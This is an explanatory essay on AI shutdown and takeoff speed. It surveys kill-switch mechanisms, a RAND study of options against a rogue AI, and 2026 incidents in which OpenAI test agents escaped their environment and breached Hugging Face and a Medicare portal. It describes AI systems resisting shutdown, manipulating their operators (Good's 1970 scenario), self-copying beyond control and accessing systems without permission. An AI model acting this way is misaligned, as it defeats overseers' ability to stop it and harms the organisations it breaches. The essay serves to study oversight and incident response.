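# Could Humans Pull the Plug on a Superintelligence, and How Fast Would a Takeoff Have to Be for That to Fail?

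## What does pulling the plug mean, and why does speed matter?

"Pulling the plug" on an artificial intelligence (AI) system means deliberately stopping it, for example by ending a program, shutting a data centre or cutting the electricity. People often suggest this in response to the worry that a very capable AI might one day turn against its makers. Machines need power and people control the power, so people would seem to have final control. The usual reply is that a new system might gain ability, or use the ability it has, faster than anyone could notice the danger and shut it down.

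Both claims mostly concern superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far surpasses the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Its speed refers to how much calendar time the transition takes, which might be decades or, on the most extreme view, a few hours. A kill switch is any prepared means of stopping an AI system, from ending one process to cutting the power to a building.

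### What a large model is, physically

Today's large AI models are neural networks. A developer trains one by running enormous amounts of data through it and repeatedly making small adjustments to its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The finished numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, are called the model's weights and are stored in an ordinary computer file. The file does nothing until an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which do the multiplication that turns an input into an output. The chips sit in racks in data centres, large buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment.

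A company with a popular model loads the same weights onto many sets of chips, often in several buildings, and each set serves many users at once. So there is no single machine to unplug. The picture of one computer with a switch on the wall comes from the early 1950s, when it was accurate. Ending one conversation today leaves all the others running, and cutting the power to one building leaves the copies in other buildings running and the weights file intact. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can start the model again.

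### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, briefly raised the idea of switching off a thinking machine in a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?". He reasoned that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", they should feel greatly humbled as a species. His subject was human pride, and he did not ask whether the switch would work. He was less relaxed in another talk from about the same year, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". Machines would not die, they could sharpen their wits on each other, and it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", though he gave no more specific timescale. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

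The argument from time is clearest in the work of Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) started from the premise that machines already acted faster and more precisely than people within a limited range of tasks, without needing superior intelligence. Anyone who wants to correct a machine has to understand what it is doing, but may reach that understanding only after the machine has finished, when even sound criticism is too late to help.

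More interestingly, Wiener treated switching off as a feedback action, one that depends on information coming back in time. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, an operator may have a working switch, but "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". One of his examples unfolds over months. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it on any day of those six months if he had known that he needed to.

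Wiener argued that machines could escape their makers' control, citing checkers programs that beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. This is weak evidence, since such a program could only play checkers, but his point about time scales doesn't depend on it. He wrote that trouble arises whenever two controllers working at very different speeds have to act together, no matter which is slower. If people cannot interfere once a machine has started, his answer was to be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want, rather than to build a better switch.

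Wiener's machines could learn, but he gave no account of a machine that builds a better machine. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. (This is slightly stricter than "superintelligence" above, which allows a few exceptions.) Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could presumably design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

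Even if each machine can design a better one, the argument doesn't establish how much better or how soon. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may become very slow without ever stopping. Good's passage gives no rate, and researchers are still working out the conditions under which the process would speed up or fizzle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) is a recent attempt to identify them.

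Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building a superintelligent machine early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which makes human control depend on the machine's cooperation.

Good returned to the power switch in 1970, in an essay that lukeprog (2012) quotes at length in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about dangerous AI. Some people had suggested standing ready to cut the machine's power supply. Good replied that "it is not as simple as that", and described how the machine might prevent it. It could recommend who its operators should be and that they be paid well. It could favour older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. It could have its critics ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned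 or executed. The story is speculative and its details are dated, but the plan requires little speed, since a trusted adviser could carry out most of it at the pace of ordinary office politics.

### How long a takeoff might last

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted takeoffs by duration in *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so political institutions would have time to adapt and people could try one response after another. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which gives people some chance to respond, though mostly with the institutions and tools they already have. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and people could hardly deliberate at all. Bostrom writes, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." The outcome would depend on preparations already in place, so a kill switch would be useful only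 if somebody had already built it and made it ready.

Other writers use the same words for different durations, so it is safer to give a number of days or years. *AI takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, defines a "hard" takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months. A three-month takeoff would therefore count as hard, though Bostrom would call it moderate. A textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a slow takeoff in which the economy might grow by 10 to 30 percent a year before accelerating further. At 30 percent, an economy doubles in under three years, which most people would not call slow.

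Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likelier than a slow one, though he did not rule the slow one out. His reasoning runs through a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success would attract money and talent, and then because the system would start to contribute its own work. He used the term "crossover" for the point where the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. After that, the smarter the system gets, the faster it improves itself. Recalcitrance might stay level or even drop, for instance if the project could improve the system just by buying more hardware.

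The equation is true by definition, so any forecast drawn from it depends on what one believes about its two terms. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to this chapter, sets out the argument in ten steps and questions whether it holds. It mainly disputes the assumption that growth would already be explosive before the crossover, or else that the crossover would be close. Suppose, for example, that Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its own staff spend about 0.5 percent of their working time searching. The company saves 0.05 percent of its working time, so its next improvements arrive about 0.05 percent faster, which is too small a gain to notice. This feedback becomes significant only when a tool does a large share of its maker's work.

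Bostrom also suggested that a human-level AI might suddenly become much more capable by quickly reading the whole internet. A commenter in the discussion below the guide asked why it would not have read the internet already, on its way to human level. The development of language models since then supports this objection, because developers trained them on a great deal of the public internet while the models were still well short of human ability in most things. This removes one route to a fast takeoff, but it does not affect Good's route, in which the gains come from machines doing the research.

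### Two different speeds

Good was concerned with how fast AI systems gain ability, and Wiener with how fast a system gets things done with the ability it already has. People tend to confuse the two when they talk about AI being "too fast". Bostrom's durations measure only how long gains in ability take.

In 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge illustrated speed in acting with a thought experiment that lukeprog also quotes. A prisoner is locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, one year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters, and an hour's meeting among the masters gives the prisoner more than a century. Vinge chose the figure of a million for illustration. The prisoner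 never becomes cleverer, so the whole advantage is having more time to think.

Either speed can be high while the other is low. Humanity might spend twenty years approaching superintelligence in public view, then face a system that can do serious damage in a second. Or a system might become much more capable over a weekend but need months to accomplish anything, because it has to wait for people to answer its messages and build what it asks for.

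A twenty-year takeoff leaves time to learn from accidents with weaker systems and to install automatic cut-offs that work even if nobody yet understands what is going on, but a takeoff of a few days is too short for either. Ord argues that if AI that improves AI makes each new release a larger jump in capability, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

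### The window and the response time

We can compare the machine's pace with the human one using two lengths of time. The response time, R, is how long people need to notice a danger, decide to act and carry out the shutdown. The window, W, is the time between the first sign people would act on and the moment when shutdown no longer works. If speed is the only obstacle, shutdown fails when W is shorter than R.

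Wiener's everyday example was a driver who sees the danger too late and runs into a wall. If we add illustrative numbers, the car is travelling through fog at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour) when a wall comes into view 60 metres ahead. With good brakes the car needs about 25 metres to stop, so the driver can travel 35 metres before braking. That takes 1.75 seconds, which is W. An alert driver with an R of one second stops 15 metres short of the wall. A driver who is glancing at a phone and needs 2.5 seconds hits it, even though the brakes work perfectly. At 30 metres per second, the stopping distance grows to about 56 metres and W shrinks to roughly an eighth of a second, too short for any human driver to react. Only measures arranged beforehand can then prevent the crash, such as a lower speed limit or a braking system that needs no driver.

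The window opens at the first sign that people would act on, which can come long after the first sign of danger. If the driver mistakes the wall for a bank of fog, he keeps driving and the window has not yet opened. Wiener's factory owner never had a window, even though his machines ran at an ordinary industrial pace, because by the time he saw anything that would have made him stop, stopping could no longer save him from ruin.

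W and R also don't account for whether an AI system would resist being switched off. Unlike the wall in front of the driver, a system that acted to keep itself running might conceal the first sign or, like Good's machine of 1970, choose the people in charge of the switch. Either would make a comfortable margin of time much less useful than it looked.

Bostrom's best-known remark on the subject is about dependence, although people often quote it as if it were about speed. IBTimes' *AI expert Nick Bostrom* reported his response, in a TED talk, to the suggestion that people would just shut off a misbehaving computer. He said this is "not necessarily so easy" once people have grown dependent on the system: "where is the off switch to the internet?" The headline overstated his claim by saying that machine superintelligence will have no off switch. He also asked why chimpanzees and Neanderthals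 had not flicked the off switch to humanity, and answered that humans are an intelligent adversary, able to anticipate threats and plan around them. Humans took many thousands of years to gain the upper hand over chimpanzees, and the extra time did not help the chimpanzees. Dependence and foresight can both make a shutdown fail even if the takeoff is slow.

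## What would have to be switched off, and how long would it take?

The response time, R, includes the time it takes to carry out a shutdown order. Stopping a single program takes about a second. Shutting down a model that several companies offered to the public took under five hours in one case, which a user happened to time. Nobody has a method that would reliably stop copies running on strangers' machines around the world. More powerful shutdown methods also stop more of the things people want to keep running.

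The table lists the switches that people who run or host an ordinary AI service can use. Only the time for withdrawing a model was measured. The other times are rough estimates that assume working equipment and staff on site.

| Switch | What it stops | Time once ordered | Who controls it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending one agent's process | One running program | About a second | Whoever runs the agent | The agent's unfinished work |
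| Withdrawing a model | Customers' use of that model | Under five hours in June 2026 | The developer and its hosting companies | Every product built on the model |
| Cutting power to a data centre | Every machine in the building | Seconds if all supplies go at once, otherwise until the backup runs out | The site's operator, and the utility for grid power | All other work in the building |
| Cutting a site's network links | Traffic in and out, though the machines keep running | Seconds to minutes | The site's operator and its network providers | Every online service the site provides |

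### Ending one agent

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model for the next step and carries it out with tools such as a web browser. Nicolas Papernot, a computer-security researcher at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that "kill switch" in his field means the ability to interrupt what an agent is doing. In AFP's report, carried by NDTV as *Can We Shut Down AI?*, he says whoever deployed the agent can do this by denying it computing power. On an ordinary server, they can do that with one command.

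The agent may not stay stopped, however. Companies usually run a service under supervising software so that it survives crashes. An operator sets how many copies should be running, and if the count falls, the supervisor starts a replacement, often within seconds. It does this even if someone stopped the copy deliberately. To keep the agent off, the operator has to set the number to zero, which requires knowing which supervisor is responsible for it. A program that a timer starts every hour will also start again at the next hour.

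An agent also needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. MuleSoft, which is owned by the software firm Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that blocks them. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. Blocking credentials handles the restart problem fairly well, because a replacement agent starts without working keys. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is a seller's claim about its own product. The block also comes too late for anything the agent has already sent out, such as an email, a payment or a program it installed on someone else's computer.

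### Withdrawing a model from every server

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals all access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not reliably check everyone's nationality, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains.

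Willison (2026), a programmer, reported on his blog that he could still use Fable 5 at 9:01 pm. He then ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The 36th attempt succeeded shortly before 9:58 pm and the 37th failed at 9:59 pm, so his access lasted about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

Anthropic could not do all of this alone, because other companies also sell access to its models. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offered Fable 5 by two routes. In a notice copied by the monitoring service IsDown in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS wrote that Anthropic "asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions. The notice is timed 1:26 am on 13 June, with no time zone. If that is Universal Time, AWS posted it at 9:26 pm Eastern, about half an hour before Willison lost his access. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched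 off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) adds Microsoft's cloud and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot to the services that lost the model, and Anthropic's status page (2026) lists Google's cloud as a host of Claude models. Each host has its own controls, and its own staff have to receive the request and act on it.

Willison measured one account on one route, so 4 hours and 38 minutes is a rough guide at best. It includes whatever time Anthropic's managers and lawyers spent reading the order and working out how to comply. They also thought that the order was a misunderstanding and that the models were safe to offer, so they had less reason to hurry than they would with a dangerous system. On the other hand, the developer complied, at least one host acted on its request, and nobody has suggested that the models did anything to prevent their withdrawal.

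The script also tested only whether customers could use the model. Willison received an error message saying that Fable 5 was not available and suggesting an older model, Opus 4.8. A service can refuse requests while the model's weights are still loaded on its chips. Refusing customers would not affect a system already at work inside the company, such as one running the developer's own experiments. Staff would have to end those jobs separately.

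Withdrawing a model does not destroy it either. The government lifted its controls on 30 June and Fable 5 was back on 1 July, 19 days after the order, so Anthropic had evidently kept the weights. Access also came back in stages. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic's own platform had the model immediately and that the large cloud hosts would follow "as quickly as possible".

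This shutdown caused relatively little disruption. Anthropic wrote that the order recalled a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and The State of AI reports that sessions in progress began to fail. But the company's other models kept working, so many customers could switch to an older one. An order covering every model would have removed that option. A developer that has published its model's weights for anyone to download can't recall the model, because it can't delete other people's copies or find out who is running them.

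### Cutting the power

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considers a local cut-off "technically trivial" when the defenders know where a system is running and control the machines, because somebody can unplug a cable. He told Hall this in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, an article from September 2026.

Large data centres are harder to switch off because their builders spent heavily to keep them powered. The Indian Express (2026) notes that these sites have backup systems to save their work in an outage. Typically, batteries take over as soon as the grid fails and carry the load for some minutes while diesel generators start, which can then run for as long as fuel arrives. Cutting the grid connection may therefore have no effect on the computers for days.

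Some sites have an emergency power-off control, which disconnects equipment from the grid, the batteries and the generators together within seconds. It is usually meant to protect people from fire and electric shock, so it may cover only one room, and staff at a large site might have to operate several. Many online services also automatically send their traffic to other sites when one loses power. To stop such a service, an operator has to disable this rerouting first or cut power to every site.

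A utility can disconnect a data centre from outside, and Texas has prepared for this. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that people call part of a 2025 state law a "kill switch" because it lets the grid operator disconnect large users remotely when the grid is under extreme stress. The law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), is narrower than the nickname suggests, because section 39.170 covers only customers that connect to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025 and exempts certain critical industrial and natural-gas sites. The utility must have a protocol for reducing such a customer's load, and any necessary equipment must be installed before the customer connects.

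The utility may use the protocol during "firm load shed", when the grid is so short of electricity that utilities must cut off paying customers. It must confer with the customer as far as feasible, and the section sets no deadline for the cut. The same section sets a 24-hour notice period for a separate, voluntary scheme, in which the grid operator pays customers drawing at least 75 megawatts to agree to reduce demand in an expected emergency. Travis Kavulla, an executive at the power company NRG, told the trade publication Utility Dive that advance warning matters for such a scheme because the data centres hold sensitive equipment worth billions of dollars.

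Losing grid power would not necessarily stop the machines. The Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6* (2025), a House draft of the bill, would let the grid operator have a large customer told either to start its own backup generators or to reduce its load. Both relieve the grid, but a data centre running on its own generators can keep computing. The Texas law shows that remote disconnection is ordinary engineering and that a legislature can require it as a condition of connection. But the law provides for disconnection in an electricity shortage, and section 39.170 gives nobody permission to disconnect a site because of what a model is doing there.

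A power cut also stops everything else running in the building. That may include a hospital's records, a bank's payment system and thousands of unrelated websites, which stay down unless their owners have arranged for another site to take over. Papernot expects computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch as more institutions rely on AI, because a shutdown would also stop their legitimate work. He calls the likely costs "enormous".

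### Cutting the network, or the chips

Disconnecting a site from the internet is gentler. It doesn't harm the equipment or the data already on the disks, and staff can reconnect the site once they understand what happened. But it leaves the AI system running, with access to everything on the site's internal network. Administrators often manage a data centre through the same connection, so they may lose their own access too, and if they cut it from home, somebody has to drive to the building.

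Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described to Hall a switch inside the chips. Each data-centre chip would need to receive a message from some authority every minute, and would stop working if none came. If the authority withheld the message, every chip of this type would stop within about a minute, wherever it was and whoever owned it, even if the owner had batteries and generators.

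Chips already in use would not stop unless they had the shutdown mechanism. Axios describes a related 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, under which advanced chips would need a valid licence to operate. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries would also have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips had it. The Indian Express reports that such design changes could take years. A faulty signal, or someone who stole the signing keys, could also switch off a great deal of useful computing in the same minute.

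### Copies on other people's machines

All of these switches except the proposed signal to the chips require knowing where the system is and having authority over the machines. According to NDTV, Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, distinguishes centralised from decentralised systems on this basis. A centralised system is entirely under its operator's control, and Abbass thinks an emergency shutdown is possible in practice as well as in theory. In a decentralised system, AI programs have permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems, and stopping everything is much harder. He divides decentralised systems into two levels of complexity.

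A system can become decentralised without any misbehaviour. A company might let an agent rent cloud servers, install software on them and hand tasks to other agents because this saves staff time. If something goes wrong, ending the first agent's process leaves the servers and the other agents running. The operator can still regain control if there are good records of what the agent started and under whose account.

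Papernot's harder case is a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. If someone used AI to spread one, he says, defenders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, "device by device by device". The devices would belong to thousands of owners, most of whom would not know they had a copy.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the cuts need to be simultaneous. Suppose each running copy makes *c* new copies a day on average, and defenders remove a fraction *k* of all copies each day. The number of copies is then multiplied each day by

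1 + *c* − *k*

Suppose there are 10,000 copies and defenders remove a fifth of them each day (*k* = 0.2). If the copies have stopped spreading (*c* = 0), the number falls to about one after 41 days. If each copy makes a new one every ten days (*c* = 0.1), getting down to one takes about 87 days. At *c* = 0.3, the number grows by 10 percent a day and the defenders never finish.

A single raid has to be almost perfect to work. If defenders remove 99 percent of the 10,000 copies in one day and then stop, the remaining 100 grow back to 10,000 in about 48 days at *c* = 0.1. The figures are invented and the model is crude, since real copies would run out of suitable machines at some point. But any plan against spreading copies has to lower *c*, raise *k*, or remove every copy at once.

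Whether a model could copy itself onto machines its developer does not control is a separate question. Such an escaped copy would also need enough suitable chips to run on.

### What RAND found for a worldwide shutdown

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, considers a worst case in which an AI system has spread around the world or is about to, can survive without people to maintain it, and threatens catastrophe soon. Vermeer examined three measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice: nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and the use of other AI programs against the rogue system. He left out cutting power to particular data centres because it is local, and missile strikes on power or computing facilities because he thought they would be difficult to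 scale up to the whole world.

The aim of exploding a nuclear weapon high above the Earth would be to destroy the electronics the AI runs on. The explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in anything that conducts electricity. At the benchmark peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna picks up 500 volts, which could permanently damage small components attached to it.

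The first difficulty is that each explosion produces a strong pulse over only a limited area. The weapon generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up for the pulse to reach peak strength on the ground. The pulse reaches more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres directly below the explosion get more than three-quarters. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and how much time is unknown.

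Buildings also protect the equipment inside them. Metal siding without windows cuts the field to a tenth, and the materials and designs of large computing facilities may give similar protection to the machines that matter most. Nobody could find out how much damage the pulses would do without setting one off. They might damage power grids more reliably, but people need the grids too. An AI with shielded robots or good backups might recover while its opponents still had no power. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack and might respond with nuclear weapons. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. Where people can identify particular targets, he would rather cut the power to a group of data centres or a region.

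The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to lower *c* by preventing copies from spreading and coordinating with each other. The internet consists of around 200,000 separately run networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. If the large companies that form its backbone all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly all of it would become unreachable. But there is no published list of these companies, most are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems would probably detect the change and start to reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also set up other routes through machines it controlled.

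The domain name system, which turns website and other names into numerical addresses, looks easier to stop. It relies on 13 root servers with nearly 2,000 mirrored instances. Twelve organisations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all twelve switched off their servers together, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because other computers keep saved copies of the directory. An AI could also carry on without the system by using numerical addresses directly, since, as Vermeer points out, people invented domain names for their own convenience.

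The remaining option is to cut the physical connections. More than 1,000 exchange points join networks, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Disconnecting everything would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and even then private links and satellites would carry some data. Vermeer considers complete physical disconnection impossible on any useful timescale.

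An internet shutdown would severely harm finance, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of essential industries. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove the copies, and organise this without the internet. In the terms used above, the shutdown lowers *c* but probably also lowers *k*.

Vermeer's last option is to use other programs against the AI. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for the AI's copies and delete them, which would directly raise *k*. Both would have to break into machines as skilfully as the AI does. Vermeer thinks this is practical because somebody would already have built a system that could do it by then.

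The hunter AI would be hard to control. It may need independence to beat an opponent that has no restrictions, but that independence could let it become a second rogue AI. Its main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on computing power from machines it had broken into. Vermeer judges AI tools more likely to work than his other options, but calls them highly speculative.

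He suggests that the options might work better in layers. AI tools would attack the copies first, an internet shutdown would then limit further spread, and the nuclear pulse would be the last resort. The order makes sense because the AI tools also need the network to reach their targets. Even so, he concludes that existing tools may offer no effective solution and that prevention matters most. He also thinks that planning with other countries before a crisis would give a country options it doesn't have alone.

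This is one researcher's exploratory study, and many of its doubts depend on how capable the AI is. Shutting down the domain name system fails if the AI can use numerical addresses instead, and shutting down the internet backbone fails if the AI can build new routes. Those are reasonable assumptions about a superintelligence. The same measures might work better against a weaker system that had escaped onto a few hundred servers, but they would be far out of proportion to the threat. Vermeer told Hall that local action could be enough for the incidents seen so far, while stopping an AI globally would be almost impossible.

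### A worm that outlived its clean-up

Security experts have some experience of removing self-copying programs from other people's machines. The Conficker worm, which infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, spread at first through a flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for a month earlier. Early versions of the worm used the date to calculate 250 web addresses a day, where infected machines looked for new instructions. A working group of security companies, researchers and internet registries calculated the addresses in advance and registered or blocked them. The worm's makers responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group extended its blocking to keep up.

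The containment largely worked, and Conficker's makers eventually abandoned it. Removal went much less well, and six years after the defenders took over the worm's addresses, researchers at Delft University of Technology still found nearly a million infected machines. A repair for the original flaw had been free the whole time, and Conficker could not develop new methods by itself. Since an organised effort failed to remove every copy even under those conditions, deleting all the copies is not a safe plan for stopping a program that can change its own code and methods.

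The comparison makes the problem look worse than it is in two respects. Once the working group had cut off Conficker's instructions, the remaining infections did little harm, so many owners and internet providers had no pressing reason to remove them. They would presumably try harder to remove dangerous copies of an AI. A large model also needs far more computing power than a worm, which is small enough to run unnoticed on an old office computer, so there are fewer places where a copy could go undetected.

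In another respect, Conficker was easier to stop. It could do little without instructions from its makers, so blocking the web addresses where it looked for them made it nearly harmless. A capable model's abilities are stored in its weights, so a copy cut off from all the others could keep working on its own.

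## How quickly do people notice a problem and decide to stop it?

An operator who controls the machines can carry out a shutdown order in seconds or hours, but first somebody has to notice a problem and decide it is serious enough to act on. We can roughly estimate how long noticing and deciding take from several incidents in 2026, most of which involved AI agents getting into outside organisations' computers.

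In the table, the event is what the agent did, and detection is when the people affected or responsible learned of it. Containment is when somebody stopped it, and disclosure is when a company or government told the victim or the public. A blank cell means the accounts discussed below give no date.

| Incident in 2026 | Event | Detection | Containment | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face: 11 to 13 July. OpenAI: alert on 19 July, attribution on 20 July | Hugging Face: 13 July. OpenAI: from 19 July | Hugging Face: 16 July. OpenAI: 21 July |
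| OpenAI's agent at an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Mid-August | | To the agency: 10 September. To the public: 23 September |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | | | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | | | |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | | | By 25 September |

### Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models. Agents running on them left the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* cites a Reuters investigation in which Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf says the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July.

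Hugging Face stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, but accounts differ on when it noticed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the attack "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on the 11th. On either account, about two days passed between the first breach and the end of the attack.

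According to Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face first asked two of Anthropic's models to analyse the attack logs, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff then switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, which had no such restriction. Nobody has said how long the refusals delayed the analysis.

OpenAI took much longer, although the agents were its own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report records an automatic alert at 12:03 Universal Time on 19 July. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37 that day and had blocked new ones by 20 July. On the 20th they found evidence that their own agents were responsible, and the company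 said so publicly on the 21st.

The first confirmed breach of Hugging Face came at 04:38 on 11 July. OpenAI's alert followed about 199 hours later, and staff needed another five and a half hours to start stopping the runs. Noticing the problem therefore took about 97 percent of the total time. An alert on the first day could have saved more than a week, compared with a few hours at most from a better switch.

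Five and a half hours is still a long time for fast-moving software, and the agents kept gaining access to OpenAI's own systems in that time. Cleanup took even longer. One agent created an administrator account at 16:48 on 19 July, and staff didn't delete it until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It could remove the agents from its own servers but could not shut them down, because they were running on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI could have stopped them at any moment but did not know it needed to, and runs of the same test were still active six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

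Four people familiar with OpenAI's testing told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once, and that employees have trouble monitoring them all in real time because each produces so much data so quickly. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name them. The company's later timeline confirms the main delay.

### Warnings that did not lead to a stop

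OpenAI had earlier chances to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents in a test and decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff repairing a failed service found more unusual activity and opened a security incident. They had a rebuilt service running the next day, but by 8 July the agents were reaching the internet again.

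If the staff had stopped the test on 27 June, it would have ended 14 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Those signals were harder to recognize on the day, when the staff had to weigh an odd pattern of activity against interrupting an expensive test, with no attack on another company to alert them.

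A person saw this alert and understood roughly what had caused it, but these people chose not to act. That matters when comparing the window, W, with the response time, R, because W opens only at a sign that people would act on. A developer could therefore have excellent monitoring and gain very little time, unless it also decides in advance what its staff should do about each kind of alert.

Few organisations have settled this. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report published a year before the attack, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also found that AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate risks, and that governments relied largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks. The report recommends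 that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reporting compulsory.

OpenAI has since announced changes along these lines. It plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, set a response for each level of severity, and specify who may pause a system, isolate it or allow it to restart. Until a company decides who holds that authority, whoever sees an alert at three in the morning has to find a manager willing to decide, and the time spent searching counts towards R.

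### Twelve weeks at the Medicare portal

The delay was much longer in Australia. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence the agent had seen anyone's personal Medicare details, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

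OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, about eight weeks later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on the company's account and reports in the Guardian, says OpenAI found it while reviewing earlier training and testing after the Hugging Face attack in July. No alarm had prompted the review. Without that attack, the company might have found the June access much later or not at all.

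OpenAI reported the event on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by emailing a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the message on the 11th. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security authority, on the 15th, and first asked OpenAI for details on the 22nd. Albanese said publicly on the 23rd that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

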